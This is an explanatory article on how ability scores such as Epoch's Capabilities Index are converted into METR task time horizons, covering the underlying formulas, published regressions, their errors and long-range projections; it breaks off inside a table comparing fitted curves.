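# Converting AI ability scores into predicted task time horizons

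## What ability scores and time horizons measure

Developers and outside researchers test AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. Ability scores and time horizons both summarise the results. An ability score combines one model's results on many benchmarks into a single number on an abstract scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A time horizon is measured in a skilled human's working time. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. A conversion is a fitted formula that estimates a time horizon from an ability score.

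People want to convert ability scores into time horizons because the scores are easy to get but hard to interpret. Epoch AI describes absolute values of its index, the ECI, as meaningless on their own, so a reader can't tell from a score of 155 what a model can do. Readers can picture, and dispute, a claim that a model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a person five hours. But few models have a measured time horizon. Epoch's index ranked 198 models in June 2026, according to ProPakistani, while the update log on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists about two dozen models added between March 2025 and May 2026. An evaluation takes at least a week or two and involves roughly a thousand runs, which METR's staff check for cheating and broken tasks. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon.

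### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure, which METR still follows with a larger task suite. The original suite held 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password, take a person about a second. One task of about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours. A program scores every task.

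METR then timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gave them the same working environment as the AI agents, and collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half. The geometric mean predicts model performance better because completion times spread out roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their length. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failed attempts probably makes many of the longer tasks look shorter than they are, because fewer than half the human attempts at those tasks succeeded.

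The model takes its turn next, inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. It attempts each task several times (about eight in the original paper, six in METR's current practice), and every run counts as a success or a failure. Where a task awards partial credit, METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. For each model METR then fits a curve:

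$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each model. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

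The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve equals 0.8, which is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$ if the curve uses natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. A model with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour task. Kwa and colleagues measured 50% horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 110 minutes for its successor, o3. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, scored with almost no errors.

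### Reading a horizon

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, not to how long the model works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty for the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it solved about a third on every run, another third on none, and the rest on some runs but not others. Two tasks that take people the same time can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

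A time horizon also depends on who is timed, and METR times people who are new to the task. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real issues from one of METR's own code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Its tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and horizons differ in other fields, as a later section discusses.

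When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to their human timings, they got a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. They think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on. Comparing a model's horizon directly with this human figure can therefore mislead, and a two-hour horizon does not show that a model has overtaken a professional.

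### One number from many benchmarks

Ability scores address a different problem. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark can only distinguish between models that score somewhere between zero and perfect, since a bad model and a terrible one both score zero. Models improve so fast that each benchmark is informative only briefly. Tracking progress over a long period therefore requires several benchmarks, and any given model will not have taken most of them.

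Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, proposed a way of joining the tests up, and the ECI builds on it. They assume that every model has one ability and every benchmark one difficulty, on a common scale:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The left side is the fraction that model $m$ scores on benchmark $b$. $C_m$ is the model's ability and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of ability to go from 20%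 to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes 13 points.

Stitching joins benchmarks through models that took more than one of them. Suppose two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 1, and the difficulty of Easy is set to 0. Model P took only Easy and scored 50%, so its ability is 0. Model Q scored 88% on Easy, so its ability is about 2. Q also scored 27% on Hard, which puts its ability one unit below the difficulty of Hard, so that difficulty is about 3. The formula can then estimate P's missing score on Hard, which is about 5% because P's ability is three units below the difficulty. A third model, R, took only Hard and scored 73%, so its ability is about 4. P and R took no test in common, so the four-unit difference between them depends on Q's two results to link the benchmarks.

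Real data contain many such bridges. For example, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142 at its medium setting. In Epoch AI's records, it scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. Judging by these scores alone, the mock AIME's difficulty is below 142 on the scale and FrontierMath's is above it.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to ensure enough overlap. Some scores came from Epoch's own runs under consistent conditions, and others came from outside leaderboards and developers' reports, where prompts and scaffolds vary. The fit uses ordinary least squares with a mild penalty on extreme values and takes seconds. Adding a model to such a scale therefore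 takes almost no extra work once its benchmark results exist, whereas METR has to run the model on its whole task suite.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a single ability is false. Models have different strengths, and a highly specialised one can get a low ability score while being very capable in its own field. The case for the assumption is that it predicts benchmark scores well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted formula has an average R-squared of 0.71, so it accounts for 71% of the variation in scores. On benchmarks with more than 40, the average is 0.81. That is good enough for a rough ranking, but a model could still be much better or worse at long software tasks than you would expect from its overall score.

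### Whole-benchmark averages and item response theory

The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Standard IRT uses a record of which person passed which question and gives each question its own difficulty. Ho and colleagues instead use each model's average score on each benchmark. For example, a model's results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with some 16,000 questions, enter their data as a single percentage.

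They did this because many benchmarks publish no question-level results, and they preferred a wide range of tests to detailed results from a few. This makes the weight of each benchmark somewhat arbitrary. If someone split a benchmark at random into two halves and entered both, it would count about twice as heavily, though no model had answered anything new. The split would not affect a fit to question-level results. Averages also don't show which questions a model got right, so the method cannot distinguish a model that solves only the hardest fifth of a test from one that solves only the easiest fifth.

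METR's time horizon curve has the same shape as the curve that yields an ECI, and the two differ mainly in where the difficulties come from. In the standard two-parameter IRT formula, the chance of success depends on ability minus item difficulty, and the fit estimates both. Kwa and colleagues instead set difficulty in advance to the logarithm of the time humans take, and fit only the ability, which becomes the logarithm of a time horizon. They also give each model its own slope, whereas IRT gives one to each item.

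### A scale with no natural zero or unit

The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. The stitching formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 7 to every ability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the product $\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$ unchanged. More benchmark data cannot determine which version of the scale to use, because they all fit equally well.

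Ho and colleagues chose their scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, the commonsense-reasoning test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65, and they note that it is not clear what a score of about 2.6 means. For the ECI, Epoch AI fixes the scores of two models instead, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Converted this way, one unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points, and o1 and o3 score about 141 and 147. Epoch AI's later table, from a new fit with more data, lists them at 142.67 and 147.06.

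Differences between scores on such a scale are meaningful, but ratios are not, so it would be wrong to call GPT-5 15% more able than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each added point raises the log-odds of a model's score on a benchmark by that benchmark's slope. On ARC-AGI, ten points multiply the odds by about eight, wherever on the scale the model starts. Epoch calls the index linear in this sense, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Other quantities need not rise linearly with the index, and METR's time horizon did not. When the index launched, a gain of about five points appeared to go with a doubling of the time horizon.

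The fixed points also affect the published error ranges. Epoch now fits the formula with Bayesian methods, which produce many plausible sets of ability scores, and rescales each set so that the two reference models score exactly 130 and 150. Those two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other interval, such as 133 to 138 for o1-mini, describes a position relative to them.

Because the fit estimates all models and benchmarks together, a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. In the example above, if Q retook Hard and scored 50%, the difficulty of Hard would drop from 3 to 2, and the ability of R would drop from 4 to 3 even though R was not retested. Epoch warns that values may shift slightly for this reason as it adds results, and that it may revisit the two reference points. An ECI score, and any conversion fitted to a set of scores, is therefore specific to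 one edition of the index.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its own index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which applies Epoch's method to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The third-party notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* report that AECI scores aren't comparable with Epoch's because its data overlaps too little with the public data. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that the first edition of the AECI assigned the score of 130 to the wrong model, a later release also named Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic corrected this in the next edition.

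METR's horizons have a fixed zero and unit because the formula uses human times in minutes and hours. METR can therefore compute one model's horizon without reference to any other model. Kwa and colleagues list this as an advantage of their method over standard IRT, whose ability scores would need a further step to become times. A conversion has to supply that step for a model that METR has not measured.

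## Why hours of human work might rise exponentially with ability

The simplest conversion is log-linear, meaning each added point of ability multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The stronger argument for it is based on how difficulty grows with task length. The other is based on the steady rise of both ability scores and time horizons over the same years.

### From difficulty to hours

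Suppose that success depends on ability minus difficulty, as in the formula behind the ECI, and that a task becomes harder by a fixed number of points each time its length doubles:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D(t))\big), \qquad D(t) = D_1 + k \log_2 t$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $t$ is the number of hours the task takes a skilled human, $D_1$ is the difficulty of a one-hour task, and $k$ is the number of points that each doubling adds. The 50% horizon $h$ is the length at which difficulty equals ability. Setting $D(h) = C$ gives

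$$\log_2 h = \frac{C - D_1}{k}, \qquad h = 2^{(C - D_1)/k}$$

Ability is in the exponent, so every $k$ additional points double the horizon, whatever the model's starting score. For example, if $D_1 = 144$ and $k = 5$, a model scoring 144 has a one-hour horizon, a model scoring 149 has a two-hour horizon, and a model scoring 164 has a sixteen-hour horizon. GPT-5 scores 150, which gives a horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes. This is close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured because the values of $D_1$ and $k$ were chosen to match that measurement.

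The derivation also requires $C$ to be the model's ability at METR's tasks, but an ECI score comes from other benchmarks. The result carries over to ECI scores only if $C$ rises linearly with them.

A common model in the psychology of test-taking suggests why difficulty might follow the logarithm of human time. It treats the logarithm of the time a person needs as the demands of the task minus the speed of the person. On that model, each equal step in difficulty multiplies everyone's time by the same factor, and a faster group's times are all shorter by a constant factor. Using experts' times instead of newcomers' would then change $D_1$ but not $k$. In practice, the factor between groups varies, as it did between METR's contractors and the maintainers of its code.

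Tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for models, so the assumption has to be checked against model results. Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate across models falls steadily with the logarithm of human time, with an R-squared of about 0.8. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests more directly whether difficulty rises in a straight line with log time, using METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. It lets difficulty be any smooth, rising function of log time, the same for every model. The fitted function is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Based on the central estimates, this function predicted success on held-out tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 measures.

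In the flat stretch $k$ is close to zero, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A conversion with a single $k$ doesn't capture this difference. The error matters most for older models, because the leading ones have had horizons of hours since 2025.

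### Two trends in time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, derive the same formula from trends over time. They reason that if capability grows exponentially, the ability score, which is logarithmic, rises linearly with time. Ho and colleagues found a linear rise in their estimated abilities, even though their fit used no information about dates or computing power. METR's horizons grow exponentially with release date, so the logarithm of the horizon also rises linearly. Since the score and the log horizon are both linear in the date, they are linear in each other. For example, if a score rose by 15 points a year while horizons doubled every four months, horizons would double three times for every 15 points, or once every five points.

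Two quantities that both rise linearly with the date will fit each other well even if they are otherwise unrelated. The age of a tree planted in 2019 rises linearly with the date, so a formula that converts the tree's age into a time horizon, with a fixed number of days per doubling, would also fit very well. Kwa and colleagues got an R-squared of at least 0.96 for the log horizons of leading models using only the release date. A high R-squared between ability and log horizon therefore can't show, by itself, that the ability score contains any information beyond the release date.

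To tell whether time horizon depends on ability or release date, you have to compare models whose abilities don't simply track their release dates. GPT-5 mini came out on the same day as GPT-5 but has an ECI of about 142 rather than 150. A rule based on release date gives both models a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, while the illustrative conversion gives GPT-5 mini about 45 minutes. Measuring GPT-5 mini's horizon at close to 45 minutes would favour ability as the predictor, while a result near two hours would favour release date. With more models, a researcher can include both ability score and release date in a regression, or check whether models that are unusually able for their date also have unusually long horizons. Samples of only record-setting models are poorly suited to this because each model is both newer and more able than the last.

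If the conversion works only because ability scores and time horizons both rise over time, then projecting a score to next year and converting it adds nothing to projecting the horizon directly. The conversion would also be wrong for a model well above the trend, which is when people most want an estimate.

The argument from difficulty doesn't have this weakness, because it compares tasks with one another without using release dates. Liu and colleagues also make this argument. Because difficulty lies on the same scale as ability, they infer that difficulty should be linear in log human time, and they test this on tasks that METR had timed.

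### Why one score cannot fix the 80% horizon

So far the horizon has been the 50% one. On a logarithmic scale, the formula for the 80% horizon becomes

$$\log_2 h_{80} = \log_2 h - \frac{2}{\beta}$$

The 80% horizon lies $2/\beta$ doublings below the 50% horizon, where $\beta$ is the slope of the model's success curve against the natural logarithm of task length. If every model has the same $\beta$, this gap is constant, and the 80% horizon is log-linear in ability with the same number of points per doubling as the 50% horizon. The derivation above implies a common slope, $\beta = \alpha k / \ln 2$, if all tasks share one $\alpha$. However, METR fits two parameters for each model, the 50% horizon and $\beta$, while an ability score is a single number.

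Two models can have the same ability score and the same 50% horizon of four hours but different slopes, such as 1.0 and 0.6. The model with the steeper curve then has an 80% horizon of one hour, and the other has one of 24 minutes. On tasks longer than four hours, the model with the shallower curve does better. Its success rate falls to 20% at 40 hours, while the other model's falls to 20% at 16 hours. A formula that uses only the ability score would predict the same horizons for both models.

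A drift in slope would also change the points per doubling. If the 50% horizon doubles from four hours to eight while the slope rises from 0.6 to 1.0, the 80% horizon rises from 24 minutes to two hours, which is more than two doublings. A conversion fitted to 50% horizons that uses a fixed ratio to estimate 80% horizons would miss most of that increase.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares several ways of fitting the curves by leaving out groups of related tasks and predicting the results on them. A single slope for all models predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian got much the same result with their own set of measures. This supports the theory, but METR's headline 80% figures still use separate slopes, so a conversion aimed at those figures has to allow for the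 noise.

A model's 50% time horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, which made its fitted curve shallow. When METR replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The ratio between them fell from roughly ten to roughly four. An ability score could have risen with the extra successes while the 50% horizon fell.

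The 80% and 50% horizons both come from the same two-parameter curve (METR, 2026), so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement that could correct the 50% one.

Tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, which further complicates the 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model averages over these differences. If the differences are symmetric, they cancel out at 50% because the unexpectedly easy tasks offset the unexpectedly hard ones, but at 80% a wider spread flattens the curve and shortens the horizon. If long tasks vary more in difficulty than short ones, the ratio between the two horizons will shift as models improve, even if the models respond to difficulty as before.

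### Scales without natural intervals

A deeper objection to the straight line is that the ability scale has no natural spacing, as well as no natural zero or unit. The stitching formula uses the logistic curve to turn benchmark results into points, and the choice of curve determines which improvements count as equal. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are each improvements of one unit. METR tried the Cauchy curve, an S-shape with much thicker tails, as an alternative for its own success curves. With that curve, the same three improvements are 0.9, 1.7 and 4.1 units. Changing the curve keeps the models in the same order but changes the gaps between them.

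Data can rule out curves that fit badly, but only if we assume that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the results can show which of two models is more able, but not by how much.

Log-linearity therefore depends on the pair of scales used, not on AI models alone. The score $S = 2^{C/5}$ ranks every model exactly as the ECI does, but the horizon in the illustrative conversion is exponential in $C$ and proportional to $S$. Both scores give the same predictions. Liu and colleagues allow for both descriptions when they call their ability parameter a log-scale measure of capability.

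Multiplying a task's hours by a fixed factor need not raise the ability it requires by a fixed amount either, as the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes suggests. METR's method assumes the amount is fixed, because it sets difficulty equal to log time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results. The rescaled abilities were almost identical to the log horizons from the straight-line method with one slope for all models. They were closer to those horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. So a horizon computed METR's way may largely be an ability score expressed in hours. Converting ability scores to horizons would then relate one ability score to another, and a straight line between them would be unsurprising.

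The measures could also agree because they share a distortion. Both combine easy and hard tests from different sources, which can create discontinuities. Kwa and colleagues saw a jump in success rates where METR's single-step tasks give way to longer ones. If the harder tests in both measures happen to measure skills that developers have recently trained their models in, progress will appear to speed up on both scales at about the same time. A single change in what the tests measure would then look like two independent confirmations of faster progress.

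Some modelling choices matter less than this might suggest. Responding to a similar worry in a comment under *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity said that many different curves fit the relationship between success and task length reasonably well, and that the exponential trend in horizons appears with lots of them.

A conversion can be useful even if the scales lack natural intervals. It has to predict the horizon that METR would report from the score that Epoch reports. If it does this for models not used in the fit, the arbitrary spacing of the scales does no harm, because a different spacing would only change the formula. A distortion shared by both measures is also harmless as long as it continues to affect them in the same way. But successful prediction would not show that a model with twice the horizon is twice as able. The choice of scale does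 matter beyond the range of the data, because it determines what counts as continuing in a straight line.

### Where the line would bend

The log-linear formula gives every finite ability a finite horizon. Kwa and colleagues point out that this cannot hold for an AI that completes every task human experts can, at or above the chosen success rate. No task would be too long for it, so its horizon would be infinite. If its ability score were finite, the line would have to curve upwards somewhere below that score.

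This could happen if each doubling of task length adds less difficulty than the one before, perhaps because planning and error correction work much the same over a year as over a month. If one-hour tasks stay at 144 points, the first doubling adds 5 points, and each later doubling adds 10% less than the one before, then all the doublings together add only 50 points, so the horizon becomes infinite at a score of 194. At a score of 159, this curve gives a horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 8 for the straight line. At 169, it gives about 96 hours, compared with 32.

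METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, so it would be hard to distinguish these curves using measurements up to 159. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports the same problem for growth over time: four statistical models fit METR's data about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly.

Horizons could instead fall below the line if long projects demand new skills, because each doubling would then take more points than the last. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's newsletter doubts that skill at tasks lasting weeks carries over to tasks lasting months. A junior developer who can deliver a major feature with little supervision can't necessarily plan and guide a project of a million lines of code. The commenter accepts that the horizon must become infinite once AI can do tasks that no human can, but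 thinks this is arguably more a matter of measurement than of skill.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the roughly linear pattern should continue for longer tasks, and they think further flat or steep stretches could appear. METR's suite contains no task longer than about 30 hours, so it cannot yet show how the pattern continues beyond that length.

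## Regressions across models already measured

The simplest way to get a conversion is to take the models that have both an ability score and a measured time horizon and fit a line through them. Ho and colleagues did this in November 2025 with the abilities they had estimated from 38 benchmarks. They matched their scores to METR's horizons, picked about 60% of the matched models at random, and fitted a straight line from ability to the natural logarithm of the horizon. They set the other 40% aside to test the line. The match covered roughly 26 models, so about 16 went into the fit and about 10 into the test. The resulting formula, with $h$ in minutes, is

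$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

Each additional unit of ability on their scale multiplies the horizon by about 40. The R-squared on the held-out models was 0.85. On held-out data, R-squared compares the formula's squared errors with those from always guessing the average log horizon. A value of 1 means no error, 0 means the formula did no better than that guess, and a negative value means it did worse.

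### Worked examples

GPT-4 has an ability score of 1.60. Multiplying by 3.69 and subtracting 4.58 gives 1.32, so its predicted time horizon is $e^{1.32}$, or about 3.8 minutes. The same calculation for GPT-5, which has a score of 2.65, gives 181 minutes, or about three hours.

METR changed its task suite after Ho and colleagues published, so there are two sets of measurements to compare these with. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for 14 models on the new suite (TH1.1). This suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. The table gives both sets in minutes, with METR's 95% intervals in brackets.

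| Model | Ability | Converted | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 109 (48–235) | – |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |

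Ho and colleagues probably used several of these models to fit the line, so the table illustrates the formula rather than testing it. The o3 and GPT-5 scores are also for high reasoning settings, which METR may not have used.

Most of the converted values fall well inside METR's intervals. The exception is Claude Opus 4, whose converted horizon is half what METR measured on the original suite and lies just below the interval. The converted horizons for both Claude models in the table are too low, a pattern discussed in a later section on differences between developers.

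The formula's value for GPT-5 lies between METR's two measurements, which differ by 55%. Some of the error in any conversion therefore comes from the measurements themselves, since a formula fitted to one version of METR's suite can't also match the other.

### From ability units to ECI points

A doubling of the horizon takes $\ln 2 / 3.69 \approx 0.188$ units of ability. Since one unit is worth about 24 ECI points, that is about 4.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ability of 1.81 and an ECI of 130, converts to 8.2 minutes, so in ECI terms the formula is roughly

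$$h \approx 8.2 \times 2^{(\text{ECI}-130)/4.5}\ \text{minutes}$$

and a model reaches a one-hour horizon at an ECI of about 143.

This slope of 4.5 points per doubling is close to the five that Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions for the time of the index's launch. The agreement isn't independent confirmation, because the index grew out of the same work and both slopes are used to predict METR's horizons. The difference between the slopes matters little near the data. For a model ten points above GPT-5, they give about 14 hours and 12 hours if both start from 181 minutes. At forty points above GPT-5, the 4.5-point slope gives a horizon nearly twice as long as the 5-point slope does.

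METR's change of task suite shifts the slope by more than that. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, or 25 ECI points. GPT-5's horizon was about 26 times as long as GPT-4's on the original suite, or 5.3 points per doubling, and 61 times as long on TH1.1, or 4.2 points per doubling. A slope through two models is crude, but neither model was tested on new benchmarks between the two suites, so the difference comes almost entirely from which tasks METR included and how it ran them.

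### The projections to 2028

Ho and colleagues used their conversion to make forecasts easier to interpret, but some of the published figures don't agree with the formula. They estimate that the ability of the leading models rises by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Under the formula, that growth multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, doubling it every 4.1 months. They give the doubling time as about 5 months in the main text, but the calculation in their footnote gives about 4. Five months would fit growth of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their interval.

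They also project an ability of around 4.4 by October 2028, and convert this to a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 weeks of 40 hours.

The interval probably comes from adding three years of growth, at 0.45 or 0.67 units a year, to GPT-5's ability score of 2.65. This gives scores of 4.00 and 4.66, which convert to 2.6 and 30 weeks of 168 hours each, exactly as published. The same method with the central growth rate of 0.55 gives a score of 4.30, or about 8 weeks. The published central figure of 17 weeks would require a score of about 4.5, so it looks about twice as high as it should be, though it is still inside the interval.

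The choice of week matters more. A time horizon is a length of human work, so a week should not count as 168 hours. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours. An ability of 4.4 then corresponds to eleven or twelve months of one person's work. A reader who takes "17 weeks" to mean a four-month project would underestimate the length of the task, even after correcting the central figure.

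All of these values lie far outside the data. The longest horizon Ho and colleagues had when they fitted the line was between two and three hours, and 1,900 hours is more than nine doublings beyond that. Even a tenth of a unit of ability, about two months of progress at their estimated rate, changes the predicted horizon by 45%.

### Single benchmarks as predictors

There would be little reason to combine benchmarks to predict horizons if a single benchmark did it as well as the combined score. Ho and colleagues repeated the regression with each of their 38 benchmarks alone, after converting each model's percentage score to log-odds to put it on the same kind of scale as ability.

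Twenty benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few for a regression. Across the other 18, the median R-squared was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, had a negative R-squared, even though METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. A later section discusses why coding benchmarks can mislead here.

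Six of the 18 benchmarks did better than the combined score. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon, and a 60/40 split of ten leaves four for the test. All six benchmarks had at most 13 models. With so few, some benchmarks will score very high by luck, and picking the best of 18 makes a lucky result more likely. Each benchmark was also tested on a different set of models, so even the 0.75 and the 0.85 come from different tests.

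Single benchmarks do fairly well, which is unsurprising because a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the rest. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, across 17 of them, and 0.68 even when the two are from different categories. Any one benchmark therefore carries much of the information in the combined score, but the combined score covers more models and still works after an individual test has become too easy.

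### A refit with newer models

*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) repeated the exercise in April 2026 with 19 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate a horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR had not yet measured.

Only Anthropic's own benchmark results were available for Mythos, so Donahue computed ability scores from results that developers had reported about their own models. The method follows Ho and colleagues, but the scores are not on the ECI scale. GPT-5 scores 162.2, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 177.0 and Mythos scores 186.6. Scores based on independent tests differ from these by 6 to 11 points, and Donahue found that mixing the two kinds made the forecasts unstable. One model, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had no self-reported score, so Donahue used an independent one.

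The horizons are TH1.1 values from after METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. GPT-5's horizon is therefore 203 minutes here, not the 214 in the table above.

A straight line fitted to all 19 models has an R-squared of 0.946, and one fitted to 14 newer models has an R-squared of 0.977. Donahue calls the newer group "post-o1", but it includes o1 and two models from the months before it, o1-preview and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two lines have nearly the same slope, about 11 points per doubling, and put Mythos at 15.9 and 16.4 hours.

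Donahue's figure is 11 points per doubling and Ho and colleagues' is 4.5, but Donahue's points are smaller, by a ratio that varies along the scale. GPT-5 scores 20 points above the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI and 35 points above it on Donahue's scale. It scores about 9 ECI points above o1 (converted from Ho and colleagues' scores) and 28 points above it on Donahue's scale. Because the ratio varies, a conversion fitted on one scale can't simply be restated on the other.

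Donahue attributes the improvement on Ho and colleagues' 0.85 to newer data and a narrower group of models, not to a better method. Part of the improvement also comes from the scoring, because 0.946 and 0.977 measure how well the line fits the models used to fit it, which is an easier test than predicting held-out models. Across 1,000 random 60/40 splits, Donahue found a median R-squared on the held-out models of 0.909 for all 19 models and 0.937 for the 14. Ho and colleagues report only one split, with about ten models in the test set, and another split could have given a noticeably different number.

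### Errors when one model is left out

Donahue removed each model in turn, refitted the line to the others and used it to predict the removed model's time horizon. The median error was 22% with 19 models and 9% with 14.

These medians understate the likely error for the next record-setting model. For most models in the sample, the refitted line interpolates between less and more able models, but for a new leader it would have to extrapolate. Claude Opus 4.6, the most able of the 19, is the closest available test. Refitting the 14-model line without it gives a predicted horizon of 8.3 hours, 31% below the 12.0 hours METR measured. That error is more than three times the median. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, so measurement error may explain much of the gap.

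Single benchmarks again did worse. Six had a Mythos score and scores for at least four models with measured horizons. Fitted alone, they had leave-one-out errors of 28% to 73%, and their predictions for Mythos ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours. GPQA Diamond gave the lowest prediction. Mythos scored 94.5% on it and GPT-5.2 had already scored 92.4%, so both were too close to the ceiling for the test to show much difference between them. SWE-bench Verified fitted much better than it had for Ho and colleagues, with an R-squared of 0.856 on 14 models. The two results are hard to compare because Donahue calculated that figure on the same models used in the fit, using scores reported by their developers.

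### Six curves through the same points

Donahue tried five other curves on all 19 models. Every curve except the power law fit the points at least as well as the straight line did.

| Curve | Parameters | R-squared | Leave-one-out error | Mythos (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.946 | 22% | 15.9 |
| Power law | 2 | 0.906 | 17% | 10.1 |
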